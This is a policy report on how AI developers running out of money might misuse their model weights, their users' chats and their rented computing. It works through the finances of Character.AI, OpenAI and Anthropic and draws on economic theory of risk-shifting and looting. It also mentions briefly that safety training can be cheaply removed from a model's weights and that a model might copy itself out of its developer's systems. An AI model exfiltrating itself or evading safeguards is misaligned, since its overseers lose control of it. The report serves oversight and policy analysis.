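# Keeping a financially failing AI developer from misusing its models

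## What a failing AI developer holds and who can stop it misusing it

AI developers train the models behind chatbots, coding assistants and similar products. Training costs a great deal, many developers spend more than they earn, and some will fail. A developer that may not survive the year still controls its models, its users' conversations with them, and computing power rented from a cloud provider. It can raise money from each of these, sometimes in ways that would harm people outside the company. Executives could sell a dangerous model to a buyer they would once have turned away, or pass private chats to a data broker. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes models, training data and private conversations going up for sale together in the chatbot company's bankruptcy. That sale runs through a public court, but a company that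 has not yet filed for bankruptcy can make its deals in private. A failing company may do none of this, and a company that loses money may be years away from failing.

### Weights, hosted access and internal use

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The weights are effectively a single computer file, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models. Obtaining that file is functionally equivalent to training the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars that the training cost. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model typically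 requires a server with several specialised chips, but cloud companies rent those out by the hour.

A lender who seizes a factory knows that the borrower no longer has it, but a lender or buyer who takes over a model's weights cannot tell from the file whether another copy exists, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Deleting the company's copy does not remove any others. The computer scientists Bengio and Hadfield-Menell warn that models with openly available weights can spread irreversibly, and that people can modify them as they like and use them without oversight.

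Most customers have hosted access, which means they send requests to the company's servers and receive the model's answers but never its weights. The company can filter requests, keep records and cut users off. Its own staff work under fewer limits. They use models for research and programming, including models that have not been released and may never be. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found no governance of this internal use. California has since required developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and submit quarterly summaries, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects that the rules do not specify what information developers must disclose.

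The safeguards that customers run into would hardly slow the developer down. Some are filters on the hosted service, which the developer can switch off. Others come from extra training that makes the model very rarely use its dangerous abilities. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) warns that an attacker who has the weights can cheaply undo this training, and the developer already has the weights.

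### Developer misuse and its neighbours

Developer misuse means harmful or unauthorised use, sale or release of a model or its user data by the company that built the model, or by its insiders. It differs from theft by outsiders, from a model acting on its own, and from customer misuse, in which an outsider gets a hosted model to help with fraud or a cyberattack and the developer tries to stop it. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* gives three explanations for weights turning up outside a company's computers: an outside attacker or an insider stole them, the model copied itself out, or the company published them. A fourth is that management quietly sold them.

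Developer misuse can also be theft from the developer, as when an engineer copies the weights for a rival. Access logs and locked-down laptops work against a rogue engineer because management wants them to work, but they are of little use when the chief executive orders the misuse.

Publishing weights or selling user data is not always "unauthorised". Many developers publish weights as a business choice, and a bankruptcy court can approve a sale of user data. Such acts are misuse only if they do harm or break a law, a contract or a promise to users, and people will disagree about whether they do harm. A struggling company may annoy its users by raising prices or filling its chatbot with advertisements, but that alone is not misuse.

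The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves of a model would not face the "reputational, legal, or commercial constraints" that push AI companies towards deploying their models safely. These constraints are weaker for a developer with three months of cash left, because it has few future customers to lose and a fine means little if it cannot pay. Its managers' incentives therefore become more like the thieves', though this does not establish that managers act on them. Most of the existing concern about insiders involves more dramatic motives than unpaid bills. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, for instance, discusses the risk of a small group using internal systems to overthrow an elected government.

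### Three kinds of company

The stakes depend on what the company holds. For a frontier developer, which trains models at the limit of current ability, the danger lies mainly in what those models can do. It can be hard to establish how dangerous a model is. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disagreed over a way around the safeguards on a model called Fable 5. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic said it had exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. A lender or bankruptcy judge weighing the sale of such a model would face the same kind of dispute with less expertise to resolve it.

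A consumer chatbot company with ordinary models may still hold what millions of people have told its chatbots. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that, according to state attorneys general, Character.AI's data includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Misuse of such records would hurt identifiable people, for example through blackmail or exposure. Models can also retain personal information from the chats they were trained on, so, as Jones argues, deleting the chats would not prove that they were gone from the model.

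Some companies sell products built on another company's model. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues) describes two such arrangements. In one, the company licenses a model, trains it further for a particular purpose and controls only the resulting version. In the other, it pays for hosted access. A company with only hosted access has no weights to sell, and its supplier can cut it off, but it may still hold sensitive customer data.

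All of them also accumulate valuable data. *The New Distressed Asset* (2026), a guide by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists internal chat archives, records of how engineers reached their decisions, customer service logs and human ratings of model answers, which other AI developers want as training material. It ranks contracts for storage and computing power just below these. The categories of company also overlap. OpenAI, for example, is a frontier developer that runs one of the largest consumer chatbots.

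### Who is in charge as the money runs out

A company can lose money for years if investors keep funding it. It is in financial distress once it probably cannot pay what it owes without new money, a sale or a debt restructuring. It is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. Bankruptcy is a court procedure that starts only when somebody files for it.

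It can be hard to tell whether an AI developer owes more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes such companies' assets as mostly intangible or human capital, and says a sudden liability of about $20 billion would plausibly make several AI startups insolvent. The valuations behind that estimate are out of date (it values Anthropic at about $60 billion), but the assets are still hard to value, because a model is worth less once a better one appears and engineers can leave.

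While the company is financially healthy, its founders and board make the decisions, though large investors usually have board seats and can veto some of them. When the company is in distress, whoever can supply or withhold cash gains power. Investors can refuse the next round of funding. Lenders can attach conditions to a loan and, after a default, claim the assets that secure it. Insolvency does not by itself put an outsider in charge, and US law sets no general deadline for filing for bankruptcy, so the same managers can go on running the same models for weeks or months.

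A company that files under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code keeps operating under court supervision while it restructures or sells its assets. Character.AI's board chose this route, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and the company kept its platform running while it looked for a buyer. Existing management normally stays, and lawyers then call the company a "debtor in possession". The people who hold the passwords after filing are therefore generally the ones who held them before. They need the judge's approval for any sale outside ordinary business, and creditors can question them in court, but neither power is enough to uncover a copy of a model that someone secretly made the month before filing. Under Chapter 7, a trustee replaces the managers and sells what is left, as happened in 2025 to the parent of Builder.ai, a software startup.

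Security may be getting worse in the meantime. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a guide from another law firm, Baker Donelson, notes that distressed companies have often cut security spending and staff. It raises this as a legal risk, because weights are usually protected only as trade secrets, and a company that stops guarding a secret can lose that protection. The same cuts also make theft easier and leave fewer people who could notice what management is doing.

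### Who can step in

| Who | What they can do | When they have most power |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Refuse a deal, dismiss executives, file for bankruptcy | Until a trustee takes over |
| Investors | Withhold money, vote through their board seats | Before the cash runs out |
| Lenders | Set loan conditions, declare a default, claim collateral | When they make the loan, and again after a default |
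| Cloud provider | Suspend computing power, notice unusual use | While the models run on its machines |
| Staff | Refuse an order, warn the board or a regulator | Early, since they see the work itself |
| Auditor | Report doubts about survival, test who has had access to the weights | At each audit, if the contract covers more than the accounts |
| Regulator | Demand information, block a release, seek a court order | Whenever a statute gives it the power |
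| Bankruptcy judge | Refuse a sale or attach conditions, order disclosure | Only after filing |

Governments can cut off access to hosted models very quickly. On 12 June 2026, during the dispute over Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models by any foreign national. Rozenshtein reports that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic was not failing, and the government was worried about what customers might do. The order would have left much developer misuse possible, because the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers and the order's terms, as Anthropic described them, covered foreign employees but not American ones.

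Other official powers have a similar gap. In August 2026, the US advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, and wrote that the federal administration was regularly blocking model releases on unspecified criteria. A power to stop a public release may not cover a private sale or insiders' use of an unreleased model.

Business partners may know more. Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly brought the Fable 5 flaw to the government. Such a partner can have a contract that lets it act and technical staff who understand the models. Its investment gives it a reason to watch the developer, but also a reason not to look closely at a questionable sale that would recover its money.

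Judges get involved late, but they can force a company to disclose information. The judge in the Character.AI case accepted an anonymous opening bid on the condition that the company name the bidder's backer, Harrison Dupré reports. A consumer privacy ombudsman helps the court by examining a proposed sale of personal data and reporting to the judge, but can't veto the sale, Spencer Fane explains.

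### What others have written

Very little of the writing on AI or on bankruptcy deals with misuse by a developer that is running out of money. Bankruptcy lawyers mostly ask what an AI company owns and whether it can transfer it. Chafetz and colleagues deliberately leave out companies that both develop and provide their own models, though these companies would hold the dangerous weights. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (June 2026) reported "virtually no bankruptcy cases of AI assets" and judged that the Builder.ai case had resolved little because it centered on alleged fraud. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy four months after that publication.

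Commentators who consider a large developer failing tend to discuss what happens afterwards. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose turning the research side into something like a national laboratory and running the data centres as a public utility. They do not discuss what managers might do in the months before the failure. The forum post *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* considers how campaigners could use a crash to restrain the industry, and one commenter there expects healthier companies to buy the failed ones. Another post, *A frontier AI company should shut down*, considers a voluntary closure and guesses that the US government would demand the weights, chips and research.

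Most of the reasoning therefore has to come from corporate finance, which studies how owners behave when their firm is nearly bankrupt, and from bankruptcy law, which has old remedies against managers who strip a company of its assets. Both focus on creditors who stand to lose money. Someone whose chats leak, or who suffers an attack that a sold model made possible, is usually not a creditor when the managers make their choice. Creditors' interests can even conflict with safety, because creditors want the best price for every asset, and the most valuable asset may be a model that would be safer deleted.

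## Judging how close a developer is to failing

A regulator who waits for the bankruptcy petition will miss the months when managers can still make deals in private. Anyone who wants to act sooner has to estimate, usually from incomplete accounts, how long the company can keep paying its bills. The arithmetic is easy, but predicting whether others will keep supplying money is harder.

### The calculation

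The starting point is runway, the number of months before the cash runs out:

runway = cash ÷ (monthly cash paid out − monthly cash received)

A company that has $60 million in the bank, pays out $8 million a month and takes in $3 million a month will run out of money in 12 months at that rate. The calculation must use cash amounts, because a reported loss can be much larger or smaller than the net cash spent. Paying staff in shares, for example, adds to the loss but uses no cash. A deposit on next year's servers uses cash before it is recorded as a cost.

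Runway also depends on payments that the monthly average leaves out, such as a loan due on a fixed date. If the same company must repay $20 million in eight months, the repayment will use all the cash it has left by then, so its runway is eight months. A forecast of total spending usually includes long contracts for computing power already, so adding them again would count them twice. These contracts still matter because managers cannot easily cut them. If $6 million of the monthly $8 million goes to a cloud provider under contract, dismissing every employee would save at most $2 million.

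The next step is to ask who would still lend to the developer or invest in it, and on what terms. Existing investors may want to protect what they have already put in, lenders usually want collateral or steady income, and a supplier may offer credit to keep a large customer. The calculation should include only money that someone has committed in a signed agreement.

The result also depends on how far ahead one looks. Almost any young AI company will eventually need new money, so without a time limit nearly all of them would count as distressed. US accounting standards require managers to consider whether the company can meet its obligations for a year after it issues its accounts, and a year is a sensible horizon here too.

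### Character.AI before its bankruptcy

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described the company's finances in a court declaration in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects the figures that the news site 404 Media took from the declaration. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, and total monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million, probably after the company added advertising in mid-2025. That peak would have covered about half of the average monthly computing bill in 2025, leaving nothing for salaries or legal fees.

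From January to August 2026, Character.ai spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, and about $2.5 million a month on staff. It had halved its computing bill in two years but was still losing $8–9 million a month in August. The published figures do not include a cash balance, so its exact runway cannot be calculated from them. At August's rate of loss, $10 million would last about five weeks, and the company would have needed roughly $100 million in new money to operate for another year. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Legal costs contributed, but the company said the business was unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

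Somebody with access to the accounts could have predicted this by the end of 2024. Investors had put in $150 million in 2023, and computing alone cost about $166 million in 2024. From then on the company needed a huge increase in revenue or another backer. Outsiders had much less information. They could see the company introduce adverts in 2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and they could read about the lawsuits. They had reason to suspect that the company was in trouble but could not tell when it would fail. The monthly figures became public only the day after it filed.

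The best early sign that Character.AI might fail was its 2024 deal with Google. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (Katz McKim, 2026) recounts how Google hired the founders and licensed the technology instead of buying the company. This probably removed the most obvious rescuer, since Google already had the people and technology it wanted. New investors would also have had to back a company without its founders. Many employees later quit because they doubted that the company would survive. It also stopped developing its own foundation models and adapted openly available ones instead, so by 2026 its users' conversations were probably more sensitive than its model weights. The deal was a good time for a regulator to start asking for the company's financial accounts, even though it did not prove that the company would fail.

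### OpenAI in December 2026

OpenAI is using up cash more than 400 times as fast as Character.AI was. The Information reported that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). According to Ehsan (2026, *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned*), OpenAI has not confirmed the 2026 figure and has more than $100 billion in cash.

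At the rate forecast for 2027, $100 billion would last 30 months. The runway is shorter at the rate expected for the rest of 2026. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves about $41 billion for the other three. That is a yearly pace of $55 billion, which would exhaust the cash in about 22 months. At either rate, OpenAI can pay its bills for the next year from money it already has, so it is not in financial distress on a one-year view. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) describes real difficulties in raising money, but its headline is stronger than these figures justify.

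It is less clear how much of the spending OpenAI could cut. The company gave investors a computing figure of about $600 billion in February, and a July presentation put it at $856 billion, reports Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Ehsan writes of roughly $750 billion in "commitments" through 2030, while Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, calls the same sum projected spending. The difference matters because a company can reduce projected spending without breaking a contract. Some of the money appears to be promised to particular suppliers. 鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*, list $250 billion for Microsoft and $138 billion over eight years for Amazon.

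The July presentation also projected that OpenAI would burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Subtracting this year's $45 billion and the $100 billion in the bank leaves about $130 billion that the company would still need from investors and lenders. This estimate is rough because it combines a July projection with December reports.

Revenue has grown as well, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50% on the second. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports over 100 million paying users. OpenAI has told investors to expect $35 billion for the year, about 16% more than it previously forecast. Its president, Greg Brockman, says business from corporate customers doubled in the third quarter and now makes up more than half of revenue. For each dollar of revenue, the adjusted operating loss, which excludes pay in shares, fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*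 (2026).

Two months before it filed for bankruptcy, Character.AI was losing at least $1.50 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI's ratio looked about as bad in the spring of 2026, but OpenAI had a great deal of cash, fast-growing revenue and investors who were still willing to fund it. Heavy spending can be sensible if the computing power brings in customers later. A company becomes distressed when its investors stop funding it and it cannot cut its spending fast enough.

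Investors can lose interest within months. In February 2026 Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $110 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $730 billion (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). In September the company sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had secured $11 billion, cut its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and given investors more time to decide. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest (Faisal, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, 2026). Borrowing would be expensive because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies. The company has also delayed its stock market listing until 2027.

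Even so, the reduced valuation is about 70% higher than February's, and Ehsan expects several large funds to take part. For now this looks like a dispute over price. The forecasts are a bigger worry, because the 2027 figure assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and spending stayed as planned, OpenAI would burn about $75 billion and its $100 billion would last 16 months. This case is pessimistic, since some costs would fall with fewer customers, but it shows that one disappointing year could bring the company close to the one-year line.

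### Anthropic after its listing

Most of the $104 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026 was not money spent, though the figure looks far worse than anything at OpenAI. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the loss to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, explains that as Anthropic's shares became more valuable, the company had to record a higher value for notes that convert into shares.

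| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion | Dina; AP |
| Operating loss, third quarter | About $13.5 billion, including pay in shares | $567 million | Dina |
| Cash flow | −$45 billion forecast for 2026 | +$3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 | Dina; Mowshowitz |
| Cash | More than $100 billion | $131 billion before its listing | Ehsan; Mowshowitz |
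| Computing plans | About $750 billion projected by 2030 | $895.4 billion committed, including other infrastructure | Hess; AP |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion in an unfinished funding round | $1.4 trillion on the stock market | Dina |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

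Anthropic's cash flow is positive, so dividing its cash by monthly burn makes no sense, and the useful test is whether it can pay what falls due. It has committed to spend $70 billion over the next 12 months, about a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its cash would cover that even without any revenue, and its November listing raised more cash, over $100 billion according to Dina and $81 billion according to Landymore. Anthropic is therefore further from distress than OpenAI, but its total commitments are larger than OpenAI's projected computing spending, and they also depend on growth. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, when the company also returned to an operating loss. Investors had first expected a valuation of $2 trillion, and the shares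 have fallen since they began trading.

### How the judgement goes wrong

Private companies publish little about their finances, so most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's comes from journalists' sources and leaked investor documents. Anthropic had to publish audited accounts to list its shares, though even a prospectus takes careful reading. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion of commitments in the October filing, and an amended version a week later gave $895.4 billion. That total excludes a further $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

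"Annualised revenue" misleads in a different way. It is typically a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, which assumes that the month was typical and that customers will stay. OpenAI's figure at the end of September was about $50 billion. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion, and it expects to earn $35 billion in calendar year 2026. All three figures can be accurate, but only the last is close to what OpenAI will actually receive that year. Landymore adds that the $50 billion was nearly $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month earlier. Character.AI could have annualised its best month to about $64 million.

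A rich parent or partner can also create false confidence. Google can pay for its own models out of advertising revenue, but a parent company is not normally liable for a subsidiary's debts unless it has guaranteed them, and a partner owes only what its contracts say. A partner's plans can change. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) describes how Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent became a $30 billion shareholding in OpenAI. Then in August, Nvidia agreed to provide up to $105 billion in support for the first phase of a data centre project for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Because that support is tied to the data centre, OpenAI can't use it to pay salaries.

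Some of OpenAI's partners could not afford to rescue it. The cloud company CoreWeave, whose expansion depends on demand for AI computing, had a cash outflow of $5.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Oracle plans to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. If OpenAI stopped paying its suppliers, they might need help themselves. Microsoft is much stronger financially, but it is both an investor in OpenAI and its main cloud provider, so it might prefer to find other tenants for its data centres rather than rescue OpenAI.

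A change of business model is also an unreliable sign that a developer is close to failing. Character.AI turned to advertising in 2025 and went bankrupt the next year. OpenAI began showing adverts in February 2026, although its chief executive had once called them a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), and announced $110 billion of new investment that same month. A false alarm is itself harmful, because employees leave and suppliers ask for payment in advance when they think a company is doomed.

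### Warning signs

| Sign | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a year of cash and no signed funding | Survival depends on a deal that the company does not yet have | That the deal will fall through |
| Revenue below the computing bill | The company needs outside money every month | That it will fail, if revenue is growing and investors are willing |
| A sharp rise in forecast spending | Managers misjudged their costs or chose to expand | Which of the two happened |
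| A smaller or slower funding round | Investors doubt the price or the plan | That they would refuse at a lower price |
| Founders leaving in a licensing deal | A likely buyer may already have what it wanted | How much cash the deal left in the company |
| Staff leaving over the company's prospects | People close to the work have lost confidence | That they have seen the accounts |
| A huge net loss | The accounts need a closer look | How much cash the company spent |
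| A supplier's promise of support | The supplier wants to keep its customer | That it must pay if the customer cannot |

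## Working out what misuse would be worth to owners and managers

A cash shortage gives the people in charge of a company a reason to misuse a model only if they expect misuse to leave them better off. Economists have a well-known argument for why the owners of a failing company might. The law limits what owners can lose, so once they have little left to lose, a bad gamble can be worth taking. Misusing a model could be such a gamble, and lawsuits and fines do less to deter a company that cannot pay them. Each step of this argument has exceptions, and some of them matter a great deal for AI developers.

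### Who bears the losses

Shareholders in a limited liability company can lose only the money they put in. If the company owes 100 and owns only 60, its lenders lose the other 40. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, compared an owner in this position to someone who plays poker with borrowed money and can lose only a small stake of their own. They argued that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000, because that owner would chase huge payoffs with a tiny chance of success. Risk-shifting is the economists' term for taking bigger risks because someone else bears much of the loss.

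Lenders know about risk-shifting and pay less for the company's debt when they expect it, so the owner bears the cost in advance. They can also write limits on dividends or further borrowing into the loan agreement. But Jensen and Meckling thought that rules tight enough to protect lenders completely would have to be "incredibly detailed", and that the lenders would almost be running the company themselves. A higher interest rate doesn't remove the temptation once the borrower has the money, and people whose private chats are in the company's database never negotiated any compensation for the risk.

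A more serious objection is that many AI developers raise money mainly by selling shares, so they have few lenders to exploit. The argument still applies to them in a weaker form, because venture capital investors usually hold preferred shares, which typically let them take their money back before founders and staff, who hold ordinary shares, receive anything. If the investors are entitled to the first 100, the founders of a company worth 60 are in the same position as shareholders would be if it owed lenders 100. Long contracts for computing power also resemble debt, because the supplier can claim damages if the developer breaks them.

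Companies that start with equity can also build up debts as they fail. Bot Mutiny notes that investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed for bankruptcy, it owed more than $50 million and was planning an auction with a baseline bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its shareholders will get nothing unless its assets sell for far more than Disney's bid.

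### A gamble that pays only the owners

Suppose a company owes 100 and can take a gamble with a 20% chance of adding 140 to its assets and an 80% chance of losing 50. The gamble loses an average of 12, because 20% of 140 is 28 and 80% of 50 is 40. The table compares a failing company, with assets of 60, and a healthy one, with assets of 300.

| | Failing company | Healthy company |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' stake without the gamble | 0 | 200 |
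| Owners' stake if the gamble succeeds | 100 | 340 |
| Owners' stake if it fails | 0 | 150 |
| Owners' average stake with the gamble | 20 | 188 |
| Lenders receive without the gamble | 60 | 100 |
| Lenders receive on average with it | 28 | 100 |

The failing company's owners gain 20 on average from a project that loses 12 overall, because the lenders lose 32. The healthy company's owners would bear the whole loss of 12, so they turn the project down.

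Owners are tempted to gamble before the company is insolvent. With assets of 120 the company could pay everyone and leave its owners 20, but the gamble would raise their average stake to 32. They stop gaining from it only when assets reach 135, and at that level their preference switches abruptly from taking the gamble to avoiding it. *Bank Capital and Risk-Taking*, a Bank of England paper, describes a similar jump in a model of banks and concludes that the frequency of audits restrains risk-taking more than minimum capital standards do. If AI developers behave like those banks, a company's careful conduct last year is weak evidence of how it will behave if it has since lost most of its money.

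Managers may be more cautious than owners. Jensen and Meckling point out that managers who would struggle to find a comparable job have a reason to avoid bankruptcy, even when shareholders would prefer the risk. Fear of losing their jobs makes these managers cautious while the company is fairly safe. Once failure is almost certain, the same fear pushes them towards a long shot, because it may be their only chance of keeping those jobs. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

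The failing company also has less reason to spend money on security. If spending 5 to guard the weights would save 15 of their value, the lenders would receive the benefit and the owners would still have nothing. Jensen and Meckling credit the economist Stewart Myers with the general point that a company in debt may refuse worthwhile investments when the gains would go to its lenders. Neglecting security requires no dishonesty, and it can expose the same models and chats as a deliberate sale.

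### Whether misuse could save the company

The gamble in the table could be almost anything, including a lawful product launch. A desperate founder can also cut prices, merge with a rival or license the technology. Misuse is the tempting choice only if it offers better odds or a larger payoff than these options, and for many companies it probably does not.

The value of misuse depends heavily on how much money the company needs. If a secret buyer had paid Character.AI $20 million for its users' chats, the money would have kept the company going for a little over two months at the rate it was losing money before it filed. That would have helped only if new funding was about to arrive. OpenAI expects to burn more than $750 million a week in 2027, and a data broker is unlikely to cover that. A more plausible gamble for a company of that size is to release a powerful model before its safety staff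 have finished testing it, because a successful release could attract both customers and investors.

The need for secrecy also limits what misuse is worth. A company cannot tell investors that its income comes from selling a dangerous model to a buyer it once refused, so the money may pay bills without helping the company raise more.

### Taking the money and letting the company fail

Some owners do not need the company to survive. *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) distinguishes owners who go bankrupt for profit from those who gamble in the hope that the company will recover. Looters take out more than the company is worth and leave the creditors with what remains, so they do best when the company fails.

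In their basic test, owners loot if the most they can take out of the company (M) is greater than what it is worth to them if they run it properly (V). When the looting involves fraud, they first subtract its expected cost from M, including the risk of prosecution and damage to their reputations. In the table, the healthy company's owners would gain from looting only if they could extract more than 200. The failing company's owners have a stake worth 0, or 20 if they gamble, so even a modest theft could be worth more to them than staying honest.

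Akerlof and Romer's main evidence came from American savings and loan associations, whose deposits the government guaranteed. Many of these lenders collapsed in the 1980s. Some had not required borrowers to fill in loan applications, which makes little sense for an owner who hopes to be repaid but is consistent with looting. The owners often extracted money through deals with companies they controlled. In 1988 Southmark Corporation gave its savings and loan subsidiary a group of companies in exchange for real estate. An investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million and regulators approved the swap, but it was clear by 1990 that the companies were worth less than nothing.

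An AI founder could similarly have the failing developer sell its weights cheaply to a new company that the founder secretly owns. A friendly appraiser could defend almost any price, because outsiders have few comparable sales to check it against.

One weakness in the comparison is that the savings and loans could keep borrowing because the government guaranteed their deposits, and no AI developer has a guarantee like that. Private lenders usually stop lending to people who exploit them. They may be less careful if they expect a rescue, though, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that governments cannot credibly promise never to bail out a critical industry. An AI looter also may not need new loans. Money taken out of a savings and loan eventually shows up as a shortfall in its accounts, but the founder of an AI developer can copy the weights without removing the original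 that lenders expect to find.

It matters whether a board or regulator is dealing with a gambler or a looter. A gambler wants to keep customers and protect the weights from thieves, and will probably accept a rescue. A looter has no interest in doing either, and a rescue would only give the looter more to take. Akerlof and Romer observed that looting was easier where one person or parent company owned a savings and loan and controlled its managers tightly. Where ownership was widely spread, managers who valued their jobs and reputations tended not to take part. This suggests watching a developer with one dominant founder more closely than one whose investors fill the board.

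### Why lawsuits and fines lose their force

A person or company is judgment-proof when it has too little to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the threat of a $100,000 judgment as if it were for $30,000. In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the harm. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

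x + p(x) × L

An injurer who is neutral about risk, and whose assets y are smaller than L, instead minimises

x + p(x) × y

As y falls the injurer takes less care, and below some point takes none.

The table leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose the gamble also has a 5% chance of causing harm of 1,000, whether or not it pays off. This raises the average total loss from 12 to 62. If the victims always sued and won, the failing company's owners would lose their winnings 5% of the time, and their average gain would fall only from 20 to 19. The healthy company's owners would lose a further 9.4 on average, which is still less than a fifth of the average harm, because a claim for 1,000 would bankrupt their company too. Insurance or a bond could make more money available to victims, but a company in this position has little reason to buy either voluntarily.

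The legal rule makes some difference. Imagine that a company with assets of 20 could cut the chance of the same harm from 5% to 1% by vetting the buyer of a model, which would take effort equivalent to 0.9. Vetting would save outsiders 40 on average. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, vetting would save the company only 4% of 20, or 0.8, so it would not bother. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, so vetting would remove the company's whole expected liability of 1 (5% of 20) and be worth the effort. Shavell shows more generally that a negligence rule can make fairly poor companies careful when strict liability would not. A negligence rule does not help much against a manager who knows that the buyer is dangerous and sells anyway.

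Victims also have to find out whom to sue. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the judgment-proof problem among AI companies that offer legal help, many of which are young and short of funds. These companies often limit their liability by contract, and their customers can rarely afford to prove what went wrong. Someone hurt by a cyberattack would find it even harder to sue, because they would first have to trace the attack to a model that its developer had secretly sold.

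If being caught closes the company, its owners can lose both its present assets and the profits it would have made later, which economists call its franchise value. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric to show that this can lead owners to take either more care or less. If the main threat to a company is a lawsuit over an accident, its owners may take more care than a rich company would, because care keeps them in business. If the main threat is poor profits, money spent on care brings failure closer, and they take even less care than Shavell's argument predicts. Character.AI faced both threats but was probably closer to the second case, since Bot Mutiny reports that the company's chief executive told the court it had always struggled with profitability.

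The obvious remedy of making companies hold more money in reserve can also reduce their franchise value. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, found that such rules give a bank's owners more to lose today but reduce its future profits, which makes gambling more attractive again. Good prospects do not guarantee caution either. Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2014), in *Franchise Value and Risk-Taking in Modern Banks*, start from the fact that many banks with exceptionally valuable businesses took on risky new financial instruments. A developer with excellent prospects can likewise borrow heavily against them, which leaves it with large debts if they fade.

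### Whose incentives count

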